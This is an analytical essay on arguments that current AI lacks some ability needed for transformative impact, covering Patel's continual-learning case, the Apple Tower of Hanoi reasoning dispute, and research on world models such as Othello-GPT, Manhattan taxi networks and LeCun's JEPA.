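# Arguments that a missing ability blocks transformative AI

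## The form of the argument and the background it needs

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that would change the economy about as much as the industrial revolution did. Many researchers and commentators doubt that today's systems will lead to it, often on the grounds that these systems lack one particular ability, such as a model of how the world works, a grasp of cause and effect, the capacity to keep learning after release, or a link between words and the things they stand for. This is a missing-ingredient argument. The systems are mostly large language models (LLMs), the neural networks behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers train LLMs to predict text, then usually train them further by having them attempt tasks and rewarding good results.

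*Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner*, by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025), is a clear instance of this argument. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI with the full range of human mental abilities.) Patel argued that large firms had not rebuilt their work around LLMs because LLMs could not learn on the job, not because management was stodgy. He had spent perhaps a hundred hours or more building small LLM tools for his podcast, for tasks such as tidying transcripts and picking clips, and he rated the models five out of ten. His human editors had become very good by noticing small things over time, and he saw no way to get the same improvement out of a model. He therefore forecast that if AI progress stopped that day, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would go away. He was responding to Trenton Bricken, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, who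 thought firms would automate white-collar tasks within five years even if progress stalled, because data on those tasks is easy enough to collect.

### Three premises and a date

Patel's reasoning has a form that fits most arguments of the kind. Let X be the missing ability and H a number of years.

1. *Lack premise:* current systems do not have X.
2. *Necessity premise:* transformative economic impact requires X.
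3. *Non-addability premise:* scaling, scaffolding or modest research will not supply X within H years.

Therefore AI will have no transformative impact within H years.

Scaling means improving a system by using more computing power, data or running time, without any new idea. Scaffolding is software built around a fixed model. Modest research covers new training methods or design changes that build on existing systems and take a few years at most.

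Critics usually focus on the lack premise, the claim that AI is missing some ability, but that premise alone proves nothing about the economy. A case from mathematics shows how AI can lack an ability and still get a major result. In 2026, AI systems took 88 hours to solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, famous questions that each carry a million-dollar prize. The philosopher Toby Ord had pointed out that there was very little evidence that such systems could ask powerful questions or open up new fields of mathematics. Patel accepted this in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), but argued that the systems had solved the problem without that ability, so it wasn't necessary for the result.

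The necessity premise therefore needs its own evidence. Patel's evidence in 2025 was that firms had changed so little, but this has other possible explanations. In a reply on the site of the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025), the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt guessed that something other than learning on the job was limiting the models on most useful tasks. In software engineering, for example, they were often confused or bad at carrying out a long task. Another possible explanation is slow adoption, which Patel rejected, arguing that skilled immigrants find a place in the economy at once and that an AI with human abilities would be even easier to employ.

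A person can accept the lack premise and much of the necessity premise and still expect transformation soon. Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the AI 2027 scenario, wrote in reply to the same essay that he and Patel had only one serious disagreement, which was about when AI would learn on the job as well as a human. Patel gave even odds that this would happen by 2032. Kokotajlo gave even odds by the end of 2028, because he expected AI that writes excellent code to speed up the research needed to develop the ability.

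H matters because, without a date, a critic can answer every failure of the forecast with "not yet", and no observation could count against the argument. Patel's version can be tested because he named 2032 for learning on the job and 2028 for an AI that could do a small business's taxes from end to end. Many of the best-known statements in this debate include no date.

The non-addability premise covers only modest research, which builds on existing systems. It doesn't rule out an invention as large as the transformer, the 2017 design behind today's LLMs. If such an invention supplied X in time, all three premises could be true and the conclusion false. A critic must therefore add that no such breakthrough will come within H years, or limit the conclusion to AI that builds on existing systems.

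The blogger Scott Alexander put rough numbers on this possibility in Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*. He used Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that a wait that has already lasted T years will probably last about T more. The chance that the next advance arrives within t years is then t/(T + t). The transformer was nine years old when he wrote, so the median wait for an equally large advance is nine years. The chance of one within three years is 3/12, or a quarter, and the chance within ten years is 10/19, slightly better than even. By this rule, a critic who sets H at ten years has much more to rule out than one who sets it at three. For an advance as large as modern deep learning, which Alexander dates to 2010, the chance reaches a quarter after about five years. The rule is crude, and it gives no information about whether the next large advance would supply the particular X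 that a critic has in mind. Alexander himself expects a shorter wait than the rule gives, because the number of AI researchers has grown so fast.

### How an LLM is built and used

An LLM is a function whose behavior depends on a huge number of adjustable values, called weights. It takes in text, split into short pieces called tokens, and returns a probability for every token that could come next. In pretraining, developers run it on an enormous amount of text. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner, estimates that the internet holds about 10^14 bytes of text, which would take one person some 400,000 years to read, according to The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT* (2026).

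At each position, the training program computes a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The penalty is 0.69 if that probability was 50%, and 4.6 if it was 1%. The program then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the penalty. Nobody writes in rules of grammar or facts about France. The model learned any that it has because they help it predict text.

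Developers next use reinforcement learning, in which they set the model a task, score its attempts, and adjust the weights so that high-scoring behavior becomes more likely. The score may come from people who compare answers, as it did for the first chatbots in 2022, or from an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests. *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (Patel, 2025) described a supply chain of companies that build practice environments in which models learn to use a web browser or to write financial models in Excel. Patel took this as a sign that the models could not pick up such skills by themselves.

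After the developer releases a model, its weights ordinarily stay fixed. Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, complains in Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, the transcript of a 2026 podcast, that "their weights never change." After release, the model receives new information through its context window, the text it can take into account at one time, which includes the user's instructions, pasted reports and the model's own earlier answers. The model can adapt to this text, often very well, and researchers call this in-context learning. The adaptation disappears when the session closes, unless software has saved notes for the next one.

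Such software is called scaffolding, or a harness. It includes memory files, tools such as web search, sub-agents (further copies of the model that take on parts of a job) and the loop that keeps a model working until a task is done. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, shortens a long session into a summary and carries on from there. Scaffolding can make a large difference with no change to the weights. *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026) reproduces results from ARC Prize, an organization that tests AI on unfamiliar interactive puzzles. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 63% on the ARC-AGI-3 test, and 99% with a new harness. Anyone who claims that "the model" cannot do something therefore has to say whether they mean the model alone or the model with its scaffolding.

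AI companies usually freeze a model's weights after release, but this is a convention with exceptions. Khurram Javed, Sutton's co-founder at the startup Oak Lab, notes that the coding tool Cursor gathers data from many users of its autocomplete model and updates the weights in one batch. He counts this as continual learning, though an inefficient kind, since no single user can teach the model something specific. If X means "weights that change after release", some deployed systems already have it and the lack premise is false. If X means "learning from one stream of experience as a person does", the lack premise is much easier to defend, but the necessity premise becomes harder to show, because much paid work may not require that kind of learning. An argument that uses the strict sense for the lack premise and the loose sense for the necessity premise fails, even if each premise sounds right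 on its own.

### Three thresholds

Debaters also use "transformative" for at least three different events.

The most modest threshold, which I will call the revenue threshold, is that AI earns trillions of dollars a year and employment changes on a large scale. Patel used this test in December 2025. He reasoned that knowledge workers together earn tens of trillions of dollars a year, so firms would gladly pay trillions for software that could truly do the same work. He expected AI companies to make significant progress on continual learning by 2030 and to earn hundreds of billions, but he also expected that something else would then turn out to be missing. His June forecast is in tension with a strict reading of this threshold. He forecast the loss of "less than a quarter" of white-collar jobs to systems that he said lacked the key ability. That is only an upper limit, but a loss anywhere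 near it would be a very large change in employment.

The term "transformative AI" properly refers to the growth threshold. For most of history income per person hardly grew, and after the industrial revolution the leading economies settled into growth of one or two percent a year. A comparable acceleration today would mean an economy that doubles every few years. Doubling takes about 23 years at 3% annual growth and under three years at 30%. Trillions of dollars in AI revenue would fall far short of that. World output is more than $110 trillion a year, so if AI revenue rose to $3 trillion a year over five years, it would add only about half a percentage point to annual growth in that period, even if all of it were new output.

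The highest threshold is full automation, meaning AI that can do nearly all human work, including physical work. Unlike the revenue and growth thresholds, it concerns what AI can do, and the economic effect might lag well behind. The researcher Andrej Karpathy expects AGI in about a decade and thinks it will blend into growth of 2% a year, according to the commentary *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*. The commentator replies that Karpathy either has something less than real AGI in mind or ignores what it would imply. This challenge seems fair. If software could do nearly all work and firms could copy it cheaply, something would have to hold growth back strongly to keep it at 2%, and Karpathy's side of the argument has to say what that is.

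Forecasts are hard to compare for the same reason. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) introduces a November 2026 conversation between Kokotajlo and the researcher Ege Erdil, and reports that Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. Erdil also gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion, a runaway process in which AI speeds up AI research, will produce systems more competent than any human expert before 2029. The 2040 figure alone would wrongly suggest that he is confidently skeptical of rapid progress in the next few years.

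### Who presses which deficit

LeCun's missing ability is a world model, an internal model of how a situation changes that lets a system predict the results of its actions. In an interview in Gamble's *AI for the Real World*, he agreed that today's models are useful and have a market, although he is often quoted as if he thought LLMs were an economic dead end. Asked whether they will take us to human-level intelligence, he answered, "Absolutely no." So he has the full-automation threshold in mind, or something near it. In a lecture at Brown in April 2026, he said that within five years researchers might at the very best be convinced that they were on a good path to human intelligence (Brown University, *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI*, 2026). Gamble, whose investment firm backs LeCun's company, AMI Labs, adds the claim that most of the economy runs on physical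 systems that LLMs cannot handle. That claim is a necessity premise for the revenue threshold and needs separate support.

For nearly a decade, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has campaigned for symbolic world models, which represent a situation in explicit symbols and rules. In September 2026 he granted that GPT-6 Astra builds them, called this extraordinarily vindicating, and shifted his doubts to how robust the ability is. He too is arguing about AGI, and he denies that Astra qualifies.

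Judea Pearl, who won the Turing Award and developed much of the mathematics of cause and effect, argues that the missing ability is causal reasoning. Afifi-Sabet (2026), in *Deep learning has given us machines with truly impressive abilities*, quotes him as saying that the machines have "no intelligence", a claim that includes no date or economic effect. According to a headline on the Chinese news portal 网易, *图灵奖得主Judea Pearl：理解因果的模型才能走向AGI* (2026), Pearl thinks only models that understand causality can reach AGI.

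The linguist Emily Bender argues that a system trained only on text lacks grounding, the link between symbols and the world, so it learns the form of language without access to its meaning. This claim about understanding supports a conclusion about any of the three thresholds only if someone also shows that the work in question requires understanding in her sense.

Sutton says the missing ability is continual learning. He treats the whole mind as the goal and estimates that LLMs account for roughly a quarter of intelligence. He and LeCun both run companies that are trying to build the abilities they say are missing, and Bricken works for a company that sells LLMs, so commercial interests may bias both sides.

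Patel names the same missing ability as Sutton, but he is the only one of the six whose argument was about revenue and jobs from the start. He has also changed his mind about one premise. In December 2025 he found it "super implausible" that automated researchers without a child's basic learning abilities could work out how to build AGI. By November 2026 he expected superintelligence by 2030, largely because of how fast AI had advanced in mathematics. He still holds the lack premise. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel 2026), he says that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems and still "can't be my video editor". But he now thinks that AI good at machine-learning research will supply what is missing within a few years.

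## What it means to say that a system lacks an ability

When Patel says that GPT-6 can't be his video editor, he is reporting a failure at a job. The lack premise is a further claim about what causes such failures. "Lacks X" can describe at least five situations: X is absent, X is weak, X is unreliable, the system has X but nobody has elicited it, or the system performs X's function in some other way. These situations call for different remedies, so a critic who wants to defend the non-addability premise has to say which one they mean.

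### Five senses of "lacks"

An ability is absent if performance stays at chance after testers have removed every obstacle they can think of and given the system ample opportunity to learn. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, describes how researchers trained nine convolutional networks, a type of neural network for images, to judge whether two shapes were the same or different. All nine scored at or near chance. People learn one version of the task from six examples, but the best network was still at chance after a million. The same networks easily learned to judge whether one shape enclosed another, so the gap was quite specific.

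An ability is weak if the system manages easy cases but consistently fails harder ones. Testing for this requires tasks of increasing difficulty, with several attempts at each. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), models took a card-sorting test in which they had to discover an unstated rule from feedback and adapt when it changed. At the easy level, GPT-5 worked out all six rules and needed six trials to get the first. Grok 4.1 Fast averaged one rule and needed about 38 trials to get the first.

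A system with an unreliable ability succeeds on one attempt and fails on the next, at the same difficulty. Testers can detect this by repeating the same items and checking whether the errors fall in different places. If they do, a majority vote over several attempts will remove most of them, but voting can't help if most attempts are wrong. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, ran this check on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. They asked a small model, gpt-4.1-mini, for the next move in each of 10,000 positions twice, and it got no position wrong both times.

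A system may also have an ability that testers haven't elicited because they never found the conditions under which the system shows it. Testers can check for this by changing the wording, tools, answer format or time allowed without giving away any of the solution. *Surprising LLM reasoning failures make me think we still need qualitative breakthroughs* gives an example in which Anthropic's Claude worked on a puzzle that asks for the shortest series of moves. When asked how to solve such puzzles in general, Claude named a suitable algorithm. Given the specific puzzle in the next message, it wrote and ran code that found the correct 15-move answer. According to the post, without a small prompt like that first question, models often fail to apply a method that they can describe well. It isn't always clear whether a prompt elicits an ability or supplies it, but a tester who writes the algorithm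 into the prompt has supplied part of it.

Finally, a system may do X's job by a different mechanism. To find out, testers need cases in which the two mechanisms give different answers. Firestone describes pictures of a cat with the skin texture of an elephant. People call it a cat, but most convolutional networks classified it as an elephant, because they relied on texture. On ordinary photographs texture and shape agree, so a high score would never have revealed the difference. (The networks could also learn the human way: when researchers trained them on pictures whose texture was uninformative, they began to classify by shape.)

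A critic has the strongest case that X cannot be added when the system lacks it entirely. Better prompts and tools can draw out a hidden ability, checks and voting can compensate for an unreliable one, and a weak one may improve with scaling. If the system already gets the same results through a different mechanism, the dispute shifts to whether X is necessary, and the critic has to explain why the economy needs the original mechanism and not just its results.

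### Competence and performance

The linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, the knowledge a system has, from performance, what it does when it has to use that knowledge. An English speaker who says "swimmed" by mistake still knows the verb. Firestone argues that researchers who compare people with machines have neglected this distinction, and that psychologists who study infants and animals depend on it.

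Babies drop their favorite toys with no sign of expecting them to fall. This may reflect poor control of their hands rather than ignorance of gravity. So psychologists showed them puppet shows, which require no hand control, and the babies stared longer at objects that floated without support. The way image networks were tested may also have made them look less capable than they were. They classified patches of visual noise as, for example, a crossword puzzle, but they had to choose from a fixed list of labels. When Firestone and a colleague gave people the same restricted choice, the people agreed with the networks more often than chance would predict.

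This reasoning could excuse any failure, so anyone who blames a constraint has to name it, remove it and test again. Chimpanzees raised among English speakers don't learn to speak, possibly because of the shape of their vocal tract. Researchers therefore taught sign language to a chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky. He learned some words and short phrases but never the syntax, which made it much more plausible that he lacked the ability itself.

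A system can also pass a test without having the ability the test is meant to measure. It may have memorized the answers, or it may use a shortcut, a surface feature that happens to go with the right answer. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) reports research from the Santa Fe Institute in which reasoning models, LLMs that write out long working before they answer, used shortcuts to do well on visual puzzles designed to test reasoning. Testers can guard against this by using problems newer than the training data, or by changing a problem's surface details while keeping its structure. Believers in AI tend to blame failures on the test and take successes at face value, and skeptics tend to do the reverse. Neither habit is justified without an experiment that shows whether a result reflects the system's ability or a flaw in the test.

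### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

Researchers at Apple found the memorization problem in a mathematics competition, the AIME. Models scored worse on the 2025 exam than on the 2024 one, although human contestants had done better on it, which suggested that the 2024 questions had leaked into the training data. So in *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) used puzzles whose size they could adjust. One was the Tower of Hanoi, which takes at least 2^n − 1 moves with n disks, or 127 moves for 7 disks and 1,023 for 10. The researchers tested reasoning models including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, ran 25 attempts at each size, and allowed Claude and DeepSeek up to 64,000 tokens. A simulator checked every move.

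Accuracy was high on small towers, began to collapse at seven or eight disks and then fell to nearly zero. Near that point the models also began to write less working, although the puzzle was getting harder. The collapse came at about the same size even when the researchers put the solution algorithm in the prompt. In River Crossing, a puzzle in which pairs of people must cross in a small boat under restrictions on who may be left with whom, the models went wrong within about four moves. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that current approaches may face "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning". *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?*, in Communications of the ACM, called the paper "pretty devastating to LLMs".

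The best-known reply was *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025). Alex Lawsen credited Claude Opus with most of the writing, and Shin (2025), in a journal-club post also titled *The Illusion of Thinking*, later added a correction saying that the reply was satire. Even so, others took it seriously, and anyone can check its arithmetic. Lawsen estimated that each move takes about ten tokens. A 12-disk solution then needs about 41,000 tokens and fits within the limit, while a 13-disk solution needs about 82,000 and does not. Zero scores on towers of 13 or more disks are therefore not evidence about reasoning. Lawsen also noticed that River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat holds three, so the models had received zeros on puzzles that cannot be solved.

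Shojaee and colleagues dropped both sets of cases from their revised paper. But the output limit can't explain the collapse, because eight disks need only about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen conceded that the collapse came well before the limit and suggested that the models were choosing to stop early, since some outputs contained remarks about not making the answer too long. That doesn't fit the errors very well, because with eight disks the first wrong move typically came around move 40 of 255, and a choice to stop early doesn't explain an illegal move.

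In his other test, Lawsen asked models for a program that prints the solution for 15 disks. Several wrote a correct one in under 5,000 tokens, though he ran only a few trials. Shojaee and colleagues answered that standard programs for these puzzles are probably in the training data, so writing one reveals little about reasoning. Both points hold, because reproducing a known algorithm and working through its steps without running code are different abilities.

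Later experiments separated the possible causes of failure. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, which removed the pressure on output length. The model still began to fail at Tower of Hanoi at around eight disks. But in River Crossing it solved cases with 100 pairs and a boat for four, and had most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where very few sequences of moves work. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) also tested Tower of Hanoi, with a limit of 30,000 tokens, and no answer was cut off.

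The most informative test of the collapse is by Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*. (Netrapalli works at Google DeepMind, which makes two of the three models they tested.) They shuffled the disk labels so that a memorized solution would be useless, supplied a simple algorithm, and asked for the first c moves of a ten-disk puzzle. Accuracy collapsed as before. In their account, the transformer makes small errors in weighing which earlier tokens matter, these errors accumulate as the text grows, and a wrong token appears once their total crosses a threshold. The resulting formula for accuracy has two adjustable numbers, a noise rate r and the number q of directions in which an error can plausibly go. For q = 2 it reduces to

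accuracy = 1 − exp(−1/(rc²)).

If r is 0.0001, accuracy is 98% at 50 moves, 63% at 100, 22% at 200 and 6% at 400. The small noise is the same at every length, though on a graph the drop looks like a sudden failure of reasoning. The formula matched almost all the data, which came from eight tasks and about 200,000 prompts. It failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition, apparently because the model switched methods between lengths, but it fitted once the prompt imposed one method. A good fit doesn't prove that noise causes the collapse, but it does show that a collapse alone is weak evidence of missing reasoning.

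If unreliability is the problem, error correction should solve it, and Meyerson and colleagues showed that it does. They gave gpt-4.1-mini a 20-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 1,048,575 moves. Each call received the strategy and the current position and returned one move. Their software discarded overlong or badly formatted answers and sampled more until one answer led by three votes. The system finished without an error. If a single call is right with probability p, and its errors are independent and all favor one wrong answer, a lead of k votes picks the right move with probability 1/(1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k). With p = 0.999 and k = 3, the wrong move wins about once in a billion steps. The model itself was no more reliable than before. Voting kept its errors out of the solution, as steady concentration does for a person.

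Newer models have also succeeded at some of the tasks that the original models failed. Blocks World, another of Apple's puzzles, requires the player to rearrange stacks of blocks. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) reports that Gemini 2.5 and 3.0 Pro succeed at planning tasks of this type. They also performed well on a disguised version, which is evidence against memorization.

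The Apple claim still holds only in a narrower form, that reasoning models of early 2025 could not reliably carry out a long exact procedure in one pass without tools. The evidence for a fundamental barrier to reasoning in general was never strong, and it is weaker now.

### Two faults and a checklist

Marcus, in *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*, maintained after the rebuttals that the paper "still looks to be basically correct". He thinks LLMs do very well on familiar problems that have no unusual twist, and are "suspect" on everything else. This claim is testable if someone measures familiarity separately, for instance by counting similar problems in the training data. If a problem counts as unfamiliar because models fail at it, the claim is true by definition. Shojaee and colleagues came close to this circular reasoning when they suggested, based on the models' early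 failures, that larger River Crossing puzzles were probably scarce on the web. A critic who defines X as whatever AI can't yet do will always be right that AI lacks X. But X then changes with every new model, and the definition gives no reason to think the latest version of X matters to the economy.

Another mistake is to prove a mild lack of ability and conclude a severe one. The Hanoi results showed unreliable execution, but the paper drew a conclusion about generalizable reasoning. *Beware general claims about generalizable reasoning* objected to this kind of leap. Lawsen made the opposite mistake when he treated a correct program for solving a famous puzzle as proof of "intact reasoning capabilities".

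A well-formed lack premise avoids both faults and meets four conditions:

1. It defines X without reference to what current systems fail at. The card-sorting test qualifies, because psychologists developed it to study people.
2. It names a measurable test, with a pass mark fixed in advance, and says which of the five senses of "lacks" a failing score would support.
3. It compares the system with real people under similar conditions. Cowley, Natter and colleagues (2022), in *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance*, set out how to do this. Without it, critics easily slip into what Buckner (2019), in *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, calls anthropofabulation, scoring machines against an inflated idea of human ability.
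4. It states the elicitation effort: the model version, prompts, tools, token limit, number of attempts and scaffolding. As GPT-6 Astra's jump on ARC-AGI-3 with a new harness showed, a failure with one setup may say little about the next.

The surviving Apple claim does well on three of these. Its definition is independent, a simulator scores the test, and the paper reports the models, prompts and limits. But Shojaee and colleagues did not test people on the puzzles, so their results don't show how many adults could write out 1,023 moves without a mistake.

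## World models

A critic who says that AI has no world model could mean at least four different things. O'Brien reports in *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'* (2026) that Fei-Fei Li, the founder of the startup World Labs, considers the term important but badly "overloaded", and that LeCun thinks it is quickly becoming a buzzword. According to 蒋's *追逐通用人工智能，世界模型多头并进* (2026), Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, thinks the term has come to stand for every shortcoming of current systems. If it does mean that, the premise that current AI lacks a world model is true by definition.

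The idea is older than AI research. In 1943 the psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed that people carry in their heads a small model of reality and of their own possible actions, and use it to try out options before acting. Researchers now use the term in these senses:

- A *state representation* captures the current situation, such as which squares of a board hold which pieces.
- A *transition model* predicts what will happen next. Formally, it gives p(s′ | s, a), the probability that the situation becomes s′ if the system takes action a in situation s. This is LeCun's sense.
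- A *symbolic record* lists things and their relations explicitly, and the system can look facts up in it and change them, as a hotel does with its list of guests and rooms. This is Marcus's sense.
- A *scene generator* produces video or an interactive 3D scene. World Labs builds these.

Some recent systems combine several of these, as *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes, but a system can have one without the others. For example, a chess diagram represents the state of a game, but nobody could use it to predict how the game would continue without knowing the rules.

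People often use evidence about one sense of "world model" to settle a question about another. 蒋 cites a 2024 study in which a network gave good taxi directions but failed when it had to take detours, and concludes that LLMs have only verbal descriptions of trips and no mental map. But that network was not a chatbot, and it was trained on compass directions, not verbal descriptions. It would be just as much of a leap to cite a network that keeps track of a board game as proof that chatbots understand the physical world.

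### Othello-GPT and the hidden board

In Othello, two players place disks on an 8×8 board, and each move flips some of the opponent's disks, so a disk can change color many times in a game. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small GPT-style network, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move from the moves so far. It learned to propose legal moves almost every time, though it received no picture of the board and no rules.

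The network could have done this by picking up surface patterns in move lists, so the researchers tested whether it represented the board internally. They trained probes, small classifiers that predict the contents of each square from the network's internal activations. The probes recovered the position, but a probe can extract information that the network never uses. So the researchers also edited the activations to change the contents of a square, and the network's predictions shifted to moves that were legal on the altered board.

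Later work found the same thing in a simpler form and in more networks. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) showed that the network encodes each square as "mine", "yours" or "empty" relative to the player about to move, and that adding or subtracting a vector changes its behavior. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, repeated the test with seven language models, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, and matched internal features to the board with up to 99% accuracy without labeled examples.

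Networks trained to predict sequences can therefore learn more than surface statistics. But representing the state of a game with 64 squares is a modest achievement, and it depends on the training data. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) gave stricter tests to two versions of Othello-GPT. The version trained on randomly generated games passed them and kept playing legally when the testers forced unusual moves on it. The version trained on championship games failed as soon as the testers did this, probably because experts visit only a narrow range of positions.

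### The taxi network and its map

In the same paper's taxi study, Vafa and colleagues turned Manhattan taxi journeys into lists of compass directions between an origin and a destination, on a map with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. They trained networks from scratch on shortest routes, nearly shortest routes or random walks. The largest network had 1.5 billion weights. For trips that were not in their training data, the networks gave valid directions 96% to 99% of the time. The one trained on shortest routes found the shortest route in 97% of cases.

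Vafa and colleagues suspected that valid directions were weak evidence of a map, and they explained why with a version of the game Connect 4. The board has seven columns and 1,000 rows, and players may drop a disk into any column that isn't full. A program that picks columns at random encodes nothing about the board, yet more than 99% of its moves are legal, because columns are hardly ever full. The researchers therefore devised a harder test, which uses pairs of routes that end at the same corner with the same destination. Any continuation that is legal after one route is legal after the other, so a network with a coherent map should treat them alike and score 1. The network trained on random walks scored 0.50, and the one trained on shortest routes scored 0.10.

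They also reconstructed a map of Manhattan from the random-walk network's directions. It had streets that pointed in impossible directions and crossed over one another. When they added errors at the same rate to directions from the true map, the reconstruction stayed much closer to the real city, so stray slips alone didn't seem to explain the mess. Finally they forced detours, replacing some of the network's turns with random legal ones. The share of routes that were still valid fell as follows:

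| Training data | No detours | 1% of turns | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Nearly shortest routes | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Random walks | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% | 74% |

In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) found a map inside this study's random-walk network. For two years, people had cited the study as evidence that such networks have no real map. From the network's activations, they could identify 99.6% of the intersections with at least 90% accuracy. When they edited the activations to "teleport" the taxi to a corner next to its goal, the network continued the route from the new corner. The map also includes the streets. When they activated one intersection and fed in a move, the signal for the correct next intersection grew more than any other for 77% of streets, and was among the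 five that grew most for 93%. The network also encodes the direction of the goal. Without this signal, moves stayed legal but the taxi rarely reached distant destinations.

The network gave bad directions because it lost track of its position, even though its internal map was good. It packs thousands of intersections into a small part of its internal space, so their signals overlap. When the network is late in a ride but still far from the goal, which almost never happened in training, the signal for its current position weakens and it can mistake one corner for another. Strengthening the signal or removing the interference prevented much of the error. The test with paired routes did not measure whether the network had its position right. In all 146 pairs that Beckmann and colleagues examined, the network had placed both routes at the correct corner, yet 94 of those pairs failed the test.

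So in the previous section's terms, the random-walk network's ability is unreliable rather than absent. The reanalysis doesn't show the same for the networks trained on shortest routes, whose performance collapsed when only one turn in ten was a detour. The network's design also matters. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) reports substantial gains on the taxi task from using 48 narrow layers instead of the 12 wide ones Vafa and colleagues used, at about the same total size. Changing the layers is very modest research, so the taxi result is weaker support for the non-addability premise.

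### LeCun's case and the JEPA design

LeCun's argument starts from how much of the physical world nobody can predict. If a glass falls off a table, anyone can predict that it will break, but no one can predict where each splinter will land. A system that learns by predicting every pixel of the next video frame spends much of its capacity on the splinters. LeCun therefore wants systems to predict in an abstract space that keeps "the glass broke" and drops the rest. (He also argues that errors compound when a model generates one token after another.)

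His design is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. Training goes roughly like this:

1. Take a video and hide part of it, such as the next few frames.
2. An encoder, which is a neural network, turns the visible part into a list of numbers, its representation. An encoder does the same for the hidden part.
3. A second network, the predictor, receives the representation of the visible part and guesses the representation of the hidden part. If the system is to act, the predictor also receives the action.
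4. The training program adjusts the weights to shrink the distance between the guess and the actual representation.

The system never generates the missing frames, so training doesn't reward the encoder for keeping unpredictable details. Some versions give the predictor an extra variable, each value of which yields a different possible future (*A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI*, 2026). To plan, the system encodes the current scene and an image of the goal, then searches for a series of actions whose predicted result is close to the goal.

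This training can fail if the encoder turns every input into the same numbers, because the predictor is then always right but the representation is useless. This problem, called collapse, has made JEPAs hard to train. *LeWorldModel* (2026), which LeCun co-wrote, addresses it with just two penalties, one for wrong predictions and one that keeps the representations spread out. According to French Tech Journal, the system learns directly from pixels, has only about 15 million weights and plans 48 times faster than alternatives that rely on large pretrained models. The result is elegant, but the system is a hundredth the size of the bigger taxi network.

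The idea has some independent support. The survey *From Generation to Simulation* (2026) describes a study in which video models' internal representations became useful for choosing actions when the models were trained to predict, but not when they were trained to reconstruct images. The survey also notes that one probabilistic version of JEPA has so far worked only in theory and in toy experiments.

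LeCun left Meta in November 2025 to pursue this program at AMI Labs, which raised $1.03 billion at a valuation of $3.5 billion before the investment, according to IBM. Its backers include Nvidia, Samsung and Bezos Expeditions. heise's *World model instead of LLM* reported that the company had only twelve employees at the time. In September 2026 AMI's vice president for world models, Michael Rabbat, said the company was in a "research and building phase" and would not discuss products, according to ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026), a summary of a TechCrunch report. So far AMI's public case consists of research papers and partnerships, such as one with the healthcare company Nabla. That is about as much as one could expect from a company less than a year old, but it means nobody has yet shown a JEPA doing economically important work that other systems can't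 do.

LeCun's point about splinters is a good argument against predicting pixels, but it is less clear that it counts against LLMs. A sentence such as "the glass broke" already leaves out the splinters, and an LLM outputs probabilities for many possible continuations, so it doesn't have to predict a single one. The argument is strongest for robots and other machines that must learn from video. Mitchell says that LLMs make many errors in spatial and physical reasoning, for instance when a user uploads a map and asks about it. These errors are evidence of a weak or unreliable transition model for physical space, but they don't show whether JEPA would do better.

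### Orbits, and a theorem about capable agents

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa and colleagues returned to the question of how much accurate prediction reveals about a transition model. Their experiment was modeled on the history of astronomy. Kepler could predict the paths of planets, and Newton later explained them by a force that weakens with the square of the distance. The researchers trained a network on the orbits of planets, which it learned to predict well, then briefly trained it further to predict the force on each planet. If the network had learned Newtonian mechanics, a few examples should have been enough for it to predict the remaining forces correctly. Its predictions were wrong, and the force laws that fitted them were not Newton's.

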